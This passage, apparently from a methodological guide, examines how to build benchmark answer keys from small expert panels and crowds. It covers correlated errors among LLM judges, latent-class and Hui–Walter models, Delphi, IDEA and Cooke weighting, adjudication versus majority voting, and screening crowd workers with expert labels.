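The guidebook makes experts 1 and 2 less accurate but raises their estimated accuracy. They now agree on 76.6% of items instead of 74%, and each agrees with expert 3 less often than before (62.4% and 58.8%). If mistakes were independent, these changes could only mean that the pair had become more accurate and expert 3 less accurate. If the guidebook instead misled them on 15% of items, expert 2's true accuracy would be slightly lower than expert 3's (0.68 against 0.70), but the formula would give estimates of 0.81 for expert 2 and 0.62 for expert 3.

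The model also overstates how reliable its inferred labels are. Assuming the two labels are equally common, the estimates in the last row of the table imply that when experts 1 and 2 agree and expert 3 dissents, the pair is right 97% of the time. The pair is actually right about 70% of the time. A team that used the model to choose items for review would skip many of those that most needed it.

With three raters, the data can't be used to test the formula's assumptions. Three agreement rates are just enough to determine three accuracies, so the formula fits perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold. A fourth rater would give more agreement rates than accuracies, so the fit could be tested. But if all four experts follow the same wrong rule and depart from it only through occasional, independent mistakes, the model will still fit, and its hidden "true label" will be the label the rule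 produces. Each expert's estimated accuracy will then measure how often that expert follows the rule.

Even raters who didn't share a teacher can make mistakes on the same items, because some items are harder. Suppose three experts are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Their true accuracy is 0.80, but each pair agrees on 76% of items, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 0.86.

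The best measurements of shared error come from LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority vote of 100 people as the answer key. If the judges' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

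Kohli expresses the problem as an effective number of votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic because the sample deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, and some of the judges' shared "errors" could be defensible readings.

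More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite this increase, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

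Both studies could measure error correlation only because they had an answer key. Without one, raters who agree because they share an error look the same as raters who agree because they are accurate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and concludes that the data can then support only a range of values. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

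### Two raters and two populations

Many fields have only two available experts, and their labels on one batch of items are not enough to estimate each expert's accuracy, even if their mistakes are independent. A two-by-two table of their answers gives only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of items that have the condition, and each expert's *false positive* rate (seeing the condition where it is absent) and *false negative* rate (missing it where it is present).

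Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem by using two populations, with the condition more common in one than in the other. If the error rates are the same in both, the second population adds three proportions but only one unknown, its own prevalence. This gives six proportions, just enough to estimate the six unknowns.

They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and false negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but those patients came from the same study as the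 sanatorium data, and because all of them were infected, their results can't be used to check the false positive rates.

A team could do the same with two springtail experts who decide whether photographs show a certain species. One batch of photographs would come from woodland, where the species is supposed to be common, and the other from grassland, where it is supposed to be rare. The method depends on three assumptions, and experts trained in the same school could violate all of them.

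- The species must be more common in one batch than in the other. If the team chose the habitats on the advice of the same school, and the school is wrong about where the species lives, the frequencies may be nearly equal. The estimates then become extremely unstable, and with exactly equal frequencies there are infinitely many solutions.
- Each expert must have the same error rates in both batches. Experts who have learned to expect the species in woodland may see it there too readily and overlook it in grassland. LLM judges can have a similar problem: *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another.
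- The experts' mistakes must be independent once the true species is given. If both learned to rely on the same misleading feature, they will be wrong about the same animals.

The last of these is probably the most serious. Suppose the species appears in 80% of the woodland photographs and 20% of the grassland ones. Each expert is right 90% of the time, except on a random tenth of the photographs, where both are wrong. Their true accuracy is therefore 81%. Hui and Walter's method would instead estimate 91% for both experts and species frequencies of 73% and 27%, and these estimates would fit the experts' labels perfectly, as in the case with three raters.

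Hui and Walter suggest that assuming independence is reasonable when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is doubtful by that standard, because both tests look for a skin reaction on the arm. For the springtails, a DNA test would be a better second rater than a former classmate of the first expert.

### Alarms that need only disagreement

Disagreement between two experts limits how accurate they can be on average, whether or not their errors are independent. The same limit applies to a lone expert who changes labels on a second pass. If two experts differ on 30 of 100 items, their average accuracy is at most 85%. The two experts who graded the quantum agent's claims disagreed on 51 of 145, so their average accuracy was at most about 82%, provided that every claim had one correct grade.

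*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this idea into an automatic check. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. For each possible mixture of labels in the unknown answer key (351 for 25 items and three labels), a program checks whether the judges' label counts would allow every judge to meet the minimum. If no mixture allows it, at least one judge must have fallen short, so in principle the check raises no false alarms.

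The underlying logic is sound, but the published example is wrong. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and labelled each pair "A", "B" or "tie". Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both be more than 50% right on every label, but a key with 6 As, 14 Bs and 5 ties would. With that key, the first grader could be right on 83% of the As, 71% of the Bs and all of the ties, and the second on 67%, 100% and 60%. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), lowers the threshold to 46%, but the same key disproves that claim too.

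Even a correct alarm does not show which rater is wrong, and sometimes neither is, because the question may have no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that a proposed answer key can be included in the calculation as another rater, but if the alarm then goes off, either the key or the judges could be wrong. The follow-up's most useful suggestion is that anyone who publishes a key based on disagreeing experts should also report the maximum accuracy their disagreements allow. Calculating this requires only the labels the team already has.

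### Screening judges for a dental coach

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applied a broader set of checks to five LLM judges for a dental hygiene coach, a small language model that gives students feedback on their decisions. Dental hygiene teachers don't have time to grade everything such a model writes, so the researchers planned to narrow down the judges and the candidate coaches first. The judges scored 1,200 responses from two candidate models, each trained on three amounts of data, on seven measures that included correctness, safety and hallucination (invented or unsupported claims).

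The first step was an audit for missing scores, scores outside the permitted scale and judges that gave every response the same mark. The audit also covered 35 responses that had hit the length limit, nearly all of which trailed off into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Recognising these faults takes no dental knowledge, so a good judge should mark the responses down. All five judges gave them lower scores for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the normal responses, at 0.807 against 0.781.

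The next check compared three judges that could run on the school's own computers with two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A local judge passed on a measure if its correlation with the commercial judges was not distinguishable from their correlation with each other. Two local judges passed on six of the seven measures, and the third passed on only one. This is a fairly low bar, because the commercial judges' correlation with each other was only 0.34 on safety and 0.58 on correctness, and a judge can pass just because the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

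DeShong and colleagues then looked for judges that favoured models from their own family, and none met their criterion for bias. Finally, they asked whether the choice between the two coaches depended on the judge. One coach scored better in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the difference did not pass their test on any measure, and part of the lead came from the other coach's broken responses. The judges' average correctness scores for the leading coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but no judge put the two coaches more than 0.04 apart.

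These checks can expose a judge that is careless, erratic or out of line with the others, but a judge can pass them and still be inaccurate. The judges may share a bias, and in this study they graded correctness against reference answers that Claude had written and no expert had checked. Similarly, raters who agree on a wrong answer never set off Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm.

A judge that disagrees with the others may also be right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses for hallucinations that none of the other four judges reported. A model like Dawid–Skene would tend to lower its estimate of GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy because of those flags, just as the formula gave expert 3 a lower estimate for not sharing the others' mistakes. But GPT-6.1 Sol may have been the only judge to notice real errors. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these responses in a review by dental hygiene experts, who had not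 graded any of the coaches' work when the study appeared.

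## Structured panels: Delphi rounds, weighted experts and adjudication

Somebody has to examine a lone dissenter's reasons to find out whether the dissenter is mistaken or has noticed something others missed. Structured panels organise this work, and most also try to prevent confident, talkative members from having more influence than well-informed ones, a familiar problem with committees.

### Delphi

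The best-known procedure, Delphi, began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In the first study, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the narrower range was right. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the journal article that later described the method, gives its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus", which may differ from the correct answer.

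A recent study used a panel that a benchmark team might be able to afford. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, needed a ranking of eight pieces of computer code by how hard they are to understand. No objective ranking exists, so they used a Delphi panel of five engineers. The steps were roughly those of any Delphi study:

1. The organisers choose the panel by criteria they set beforehand. Arvan and colleagues required senior-level experience of real projects, judged partly by career progression and mentoring.
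2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The engineers summarised what each piece of code did, assessed its difficulty and ranked all eight.
3. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. For numerical questions, this usually includes the median and the range covered by the middle half of the answers. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, experts outside that range must defend their answer or reconsider it.
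4. The experts answer again, and may keep their original answer.
5. The process ends according to a rule fixed in advance. Arvan and colleagues planned three rounds.

Without a fixed stopping rule, the organisers could keep adding rounds until they got an answer they liked. Many studies also define consensus numerically, but the definitions differ, so a claim that experts reached consensus means little unless the study gives its rule. The *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) accepted an item when 80% of ratings were in the top third of a nine-point scale and rejected it when 80% were in the bottom third. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used a stricter rule for its five-point scales, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within a point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

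### The RAND/UCLA method

Doctors use the *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* to decide which treatments suit which patients. In the standard version, about nine panellists privately rate each option from 1 (the harms far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the harms). They then meet to discuss their ratings and privately rate every option again. A median of 7 to 9 makes an option appropriate, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. An option is also uncertain, whatever its median, if at least three of the nine ratings are from 1 to 3 and at least three are from 7 to 9.

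*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adapted this method for a benchmark of medical advice. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases. Their ratings counted as concordant if they fell within three neighbouring points on the scale, as they did for 95.5% of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate.

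Three people choosing numbers at random would be concordant only 19% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. But ratings of 6, 7 and 8 count as concordant even though one physician rated the action uncertain and the other two rated it appropriate. The 95.5% also excludes actions rated uncertain overall, where strongly opposed ratings often end up.

Wu and colleagues were stricter about severe harm, moving an error to a lower category unless all three physicians called it severe. If each physician recognises a severe harm 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will do so only 73% of the time. The rule reduces false alarms but misses some severe harms, so the benchmark may understate how dangerous a system's advice is.

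### Allowing discussion: the IDEA protocol

Delphi participants can read each other's reasons but can't easily ask what somebody meant. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Burgman and others developed in Melbourne, adds a conversation between two private estimates:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth.
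2. The group sees everyone's estimates without names and discusses them. A facilitator asks for evidence and counterarguments and clears up differences in how people read the question.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The IDEA protocol doesn't require experts to agree, so the group has less reason to pressure a dissenter. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested it with 76 people who predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones, and the second round improved both, partly by removing ambiguities in the questions.

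Older evidence on discussion is less encouraging. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes an experiment in which graduate students answered 20 factual questions, either in face-to-face groups that tried to reach a consensus or through anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group on seven. A second experiment was closer to IDEA, because students discussed the questions in small groups and then made individual estimates. Discussion made the overall median more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on eight.

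These experiments were small and used questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Participants had little evidence to share, so discussion could add little. Specialists who can point to a feature in a photograph or a step in a proof should gain more from discussion.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on *calibration questions*, which are numerical questions from the same field whose answers are already known. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

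The expert's *statistical accuracy* measures how well the results fit those percentages. If *p* is the expected share for each interval and *s* the share of true values that actually fell there, the mismatch is

*I* = sum of *s* ln(*s* / *p*) over the four intervals

The statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With *N* questions, this is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*.

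An expert could score well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures *informativeness*, the sum of *p* ln(*p* / *r*), where *r* is the share of the whole scale that each interval takes up. Narrower ranges score higher. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of the springtails in each of ten soil samples belong to one species. The organisers know the true values, which are 15, 35, 43, 47, 48, 52, 53, 58, 65 and 75. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three numbers for every sample, and the scale runs from 0 to 100.

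| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% estimates | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 57% | 43% | 0% |

Expert C is the most precise but gets no weight, because six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges, when only one should have. For a new sample of unknown composition, the combined estimate would average A's and B's probability distributions using these weights.

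With only ten questions, a single one can change the weights substantially. If the second true value had been 19 instead of 35, it would have fallen just outside A's range, reducing A's statistical accuracy to 0.24 and A's weight from 57% to 32%.

Because of this fragility, researchers have long disputed whether performance weights are worth the effort. Testing the weights on the same questions used to set them gives them an unfair advantage, and they nearly always beat equal weights on such tests. *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (Clemen, 2008) instead left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the omitted question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen about one time in five by chance.

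Cooke objected that leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it, and the weights are then tested on that same question. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies.

Performance weighting still scored higher on the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness. On new questions, the performance-weighted estimates were roughly twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had lower statistical accuracy. Someone who wants a sharp estimate might reasonably choose performance weights, but there is a decent case for equal weights if the main aim is to have ranges that contain the truth as often as they should.

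The model suits benchmarks whose answers are uncertain quantities, but it can't be used as it stands for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". Unlike the latent-class models, it can detect a mistake that all the experts share, if the mistake also shows up on the calibration questions. However, somebody has to write those questions and establish their answers, and a field with three specialists may not have ten suitable questions.

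### Voting against adjudication

For most labels, the practical choice is between counting the experts' votes and having them settle their disagreements. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on photographs from diabetic retinopathy screening. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable images on a five-point scale. They then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed on a grade.

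Adjudication changed 113 of the grades that a majority vote would have given, 97 of them towards more severe disease. The majority vote would have missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 images that adjudication graded as moderate or worse. It would have graded 22 of those 25 as healthy, along with 58 images that adjudication graded as mild. In each of these 80 cases, two specialists had initially recorded no disease, and the third, who had seen some, eventually persuaded them.

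Krause and colleagues also compared the adjudicated grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist classify the 193 differences. The most common cause (36%) was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that may be only a few pixels wide. Another 20% came from confusing real lesions with artefacts such as dust on the lens. In 16%, the groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, a distinction that can change the grade from mild to moderate.

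Majority voting corrects random errors, but it works badly when most raters tend to miss the same small thing. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) still relied on it, taking the majority grade of five retina specialists as the truth. Individual specialists missed the problem in 20% of the images that the majority judged serious enough to refer, but raised false alarms on less than 1% of the others. Because misses were so much more common than false alarms, at least three of the five specialists probably missed the disease in some eyes, which would then have been labeled healthy.

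The choice of answer key also affected how much Google's software seemed to have improved. The values below are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it.

| Answer key | Original model | Original model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
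| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The older model scored higher on the vote-based key than on the adjudicated key, which made the total improvement look smaller (0.034 instead of 0.044). The final model scored the same on both keys, so adjudication affected its score less than the 11.9% might suggest.

We shouldn't treat the adjudicated grades as the truth, either. The specialists refined the boundaries between grades as they went, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than they usually are in the clinic. Some of the "missed" disease may therefore reflect a stricter standard. The specialists also never discussed images they had agreed on from the start, so any error all three made at first stayed in the final grades.

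A later study in Thailand shows how much adjudicating mainly disagreements can inflate measured accuracy. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had specialists adjudicate mainly the images on which the software and local graders disagreed. By that standard, the software caught 96.8% of moderate or worse cases and the local graders caught 73.4%. The team then sent the specialists a random 5% of the agreed images, and they accepted the shared grade 96.2% of the time. Agreed images were so numerous that the remaining 3.8% implied many missed cases. Extrapolating to all the images lowered the estimated detection rates to 86.2% for the software and 61.1% for the local graders. Anyone who adjudicates disagreements should also send the panel a random sample of agreements.

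### Adjudication in recent AI evaluations

The difference can be far larger when raters are looking for errors in long texts. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbots' answers to health questions, one section at a time. The annotators agreed on 1,339 sections, finding an error in only six of them. GPT-5, as an LLM judge, flagged many more. Measured against the agreed labels, only 2% of its flags were right, a precision that would make it useless.

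Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and to professional fact-checkers who had to find published evidence. GPT-5's precision was 90% against either group's verdicts, while the average annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors. GPT-5's first score had been very low mostly because the annotators had missed errors that it found.

The 90% is probably too high. Many sections went to adjudication because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the adjudicators read its comments before giving their final verdict. Some who had seen no error at first changed their minds after reading them, and a persuasive but wrong comment could have had the same effect. The adjudicators also disagreed at times. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections they shared, and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%.

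One safeguard is to have experts write down their reasons before they see anyone else's. In Gull and colleagues' study, experts labelled the steps in AI-written engineering solutions, then wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 steps they had marked wrong. They later did a blind adjudication of the 255 steps on which they had disagreed.

Since expert panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried to simulate them. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave language models the personas of different experts and had them exchange reasons and revise their estimates over several rounds. On quantities with known values, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. They also agreed with real expert panels on most questions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had less success when it gave models two experts' original labels and had them simulate the discussion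 that followed. The simulation reached the experts' actual consensus in only about half of the cases, with or without personas.

The results don't really conflict, because the tasks were very different and a high correlation is easier to achieve than an exact match on a category. But *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* also found higher agreement between labels from one model playing different experts (kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90) than between labels from different models playing the same expert (0.48 to 0.64). A panel of personas played by one model is therefore probably closer to one rater than to several.

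### Do rounds produce truth or conformity?

The main objection to panels is that people move towards the group's view just because the group holds it. Sackman (1974) concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

Dalkey knew the answers to his questions, so his experiments provide evidence for both sides. After one round of feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median moved, then, it improved 64% of the time. This was partly because people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it. When the less accurate people moved towards the middle, the group's answer improved.

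Between Delphi rounds, people moved their answers much more toward those of the other group members than toward the truth. The spread of answers shrank faster than the error, so the group looked surer than its accuracy justified. Further rounds didn't reliably help. In one experiment, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. In another, sharing people's reasons improved answers no more than sharing the numbers alone. This is some evidence against the view that Delphi works because experts learn from each other's arguments, although the participants were students guessing at almanac facts and may not have had many good arguments to offer.

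Experts who are looking at evidence seem less likely to yield to group pressure. In the 80 retinal images that two specialists had called healthy, the majority gave way to a single dissenter, the opposite of what simple conformity predicts. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used a Delphi panel to set a reference for AI systems' views on teaching, and 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. Two more statements reached consensus in the third round, after the organisers added concrete examples, so unclear wording may have caused some of the earlier disagreement.

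A dissenter might still win by being senior or stubborn instead of right. If that happened often, panels with different members should reach different verdicts. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three specialists adjudicated the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely and at different times. Each remote panel agreed closely with the in-person panel, with a weighted kappa between 0.92 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the verdicts didn't depend on one forceful member.

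Adjudication can't rule out errors that all retina specialists learn in training, and voting may be just as repeatable. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) had very experienced readers grade 129 eyes by adjudication, by majority vote and singly, then repeated each process. All three methods were reproducible. Majority vote was slightly more reproducible than the others, but it left 11% of eyes ungraded, against 1.5% for the others. Adjudication is useful because it catches things most raters overlook, and readers with over ten years' practice may overlook less.

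The objection that discussion produces conformity seems right about numerical guesses that nobody can check, but much weaker where a dissenter can cite evidence. In both cases, agreement after discussion is poor evidence of reliability, because the procedure is designed to produce it. Agreement coefficients should come from the labels experts assigned privately before discussion.

### What three to five experts can settle

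Most benchmark teams in specialised fields will struggle to recruit even five experts. A panel that small can catch slips, misread questions and overlooked evidence, because one person who notices the problem can show it to the others, but its agreement cannot show that the field agrees. Suppose specialists are evenly divided on a question and a team picks its panel at random. Three experts will be unanimous 25% of the time. With five, at least four will take the same side 37.5% of the time, which meets an 80% consensus threshold. With nine, the chance of meeting that threshold is about 4%.

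Anonymity is also harder to maintain in small panels. In a field of six people, everyone may recognise everyone else's arguments, and on a panel of two, each expert knows who gave the other answer. Private first answers are still useful because they record what each person thought before hearing from someone who could influence them, such as a former supervisor.

The labels that led to the final label should therefore be kept alongside it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each rater's original label, the adjudicated label and the version of the marking instructions, so that someone who later revises the instructions can see which definition produced each result. The Delphi study on education similarly published 29 of its 48 statements as consensus after the second round and the other 19 as dissent. None of the four statements about emotions reached consensus.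 Without the record of dissent, a reader might have assumed that an AI system that departed from the median on those four statements had made a mistake.

Discussion cannot resolve some disagreements because the question has more than one defensible answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* has a senior expert settle ordinary disputes but sends cases of "reasonable pluralism" to a larger group of experts, who still decide on a single label. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses the median of three experts as a reference without treating it as ground truth, and tests whether a model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

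*AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how urgently a patient needs care. The 217 cases it treats as ambiguous are ones on which physicians disagreed. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to adjudicate, it rejected the most common rating in 77 of the 165 cases that had one. This doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 or the physicians were right, so using its verdicts as the answer key would have replaced the physicians' unresolved disagreement with one model's opinion.

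Keeping a record of dissent also lets a team score every system twice, with and without the disputed items. If one model leads by four points on the full test but the lead disappears without the disputed items, the ranking depends on how the panel settled them.

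## Training and filtering a crowd with a few expert labels

A panel of specialists may be willing to discuss a few hundred items, but probably not thousands. For larger sets, a team can use the experts' labels to train and test non-experts, who then label the rest. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Experts label a small set of items, ideally with several experts on each.
2. The team uses some of these items as lessons, showing each crowd worker the expert label after they answer.
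3. It hides others among the new items as known-answer items. These must be different from the lessons, or workers could pass from memory.
4. It discards the votes of workers who do badly on the hidden items, or gives those votes less weight.
5. It combines the remaining votes on each new item.
6. It sends items with divided votes back to the experts.

Interviews in *Data Annotation as Measurement* show that teams find it hard to choose a pass mark. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems notice early signs of danger in videos, screened workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk on 50 expert-labelled videos. It kept seven who agreed with the experts on more than 98% of categorical labels. If each video has one such label, workers needed a perfect score to pass, because 49 out of 50 is exactly 98%. A worker who is right 98% of the time would then pass only 36%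 of the time, so a mark this strict would turn away many good raters.

Too few hidden known-answer items cause the opposite problem, because a weak annotator can pass by luck. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, made these items 2% of the work. At that rate, an annotator sees ten of them in 500 comments. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% on ten items, but only an 8% chance on fifty. The study had other safeguards, including a qualifying round and a senior validator who settled disagreements.

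Raters' accuracy on hidden items can also determine how much each vote counts. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that if raters make independent mistakes and there are two equally likely labels, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second. The Dawid–Skene model can supply similar weights without known answers, but it is more easily misled.

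### The arithmetic of majority voting

If *n* raters are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that a majority is right is

*P* = sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. For nine raters who are each right 70% of the time, adding up the chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives about 90%.

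| Accuracy of each rater | 3 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable if each voter is more than 50% likely to be right, and less reliable if each is less than 50% likely to be right.

Non-specialists are often right less than half the time on difficult specialist items, because people who don't know the answer usually follow a sensible clue that misleads on that item rather than guessing at random. If a rare springtail looks almost exactly like a common one, most non-specialists will name the common one, and asking more of them will only produce a larger majority for the wrong name.

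A crowd's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority vote of nine raters will be right on nearly all of the easier items but only 27% of the harder ones, or 70.6% overall. This is barely better than a single rater and well below the 90% that the table gives for raters with 70% accuracy.

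*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports a similar result from two small language models that answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Taking the most common answer raised the first model's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for that model and 65.7% for the other. Even on the questions where the first model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. A team that sent only divided votes to experts would have missed many of the errors.

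Shared error also limits what a good crowd can achieve. Suppose nine raters are each right 70% of the time, but all make the same mistake on one item in five. They are then right 87.5% of the time on the other items, where their majority is almost always correct. Overall, the majority is right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent, and adding more raters who share the same weakness cannot raise it above 80%.

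Shared errors are hard to remove from a crowd of language models. Giving each attempt a different strategy did not solve the problem in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics. Ignoring these errors can change an evaluation's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

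Human crowds may be more varied, but their members may all consult the same chatbot. Some practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* were struggling to stop crowd workers from using language models. If nine workers paste an item into the same model, their nine votes may all be that model's answer.

### Lung ultrasound: a crowd against six experts

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested most of this procedure on 2,384 ultrasound clips from 203 emergency patients. Raters looked for B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of lung congestion. They labelled each clip as having no B-lines, one or more discrete B-lines, or confluent B-lines, which are thicker bands.

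Six experts labelled 393 clips, spending an average of 1.7 hours each. The majority label became the reference, with ties broken at random. Duggan and colleagues used 195 of these clips to train the crowd and kept the other 198, from different patients, to test it.

The crowd came from DiagnosUs, a phone app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical data. Over eight days, 426 people gave 99,238 opinions for $1,100 in total prizes. Users saw the reference label after answering a training clip but got no feedback on test clips. An opinion counted only if the user had matched the reference label on at least 80% of their last 50 training clips. This left 34,363 opinions from 114 people, and the most common label on each clip became the crowd's label.

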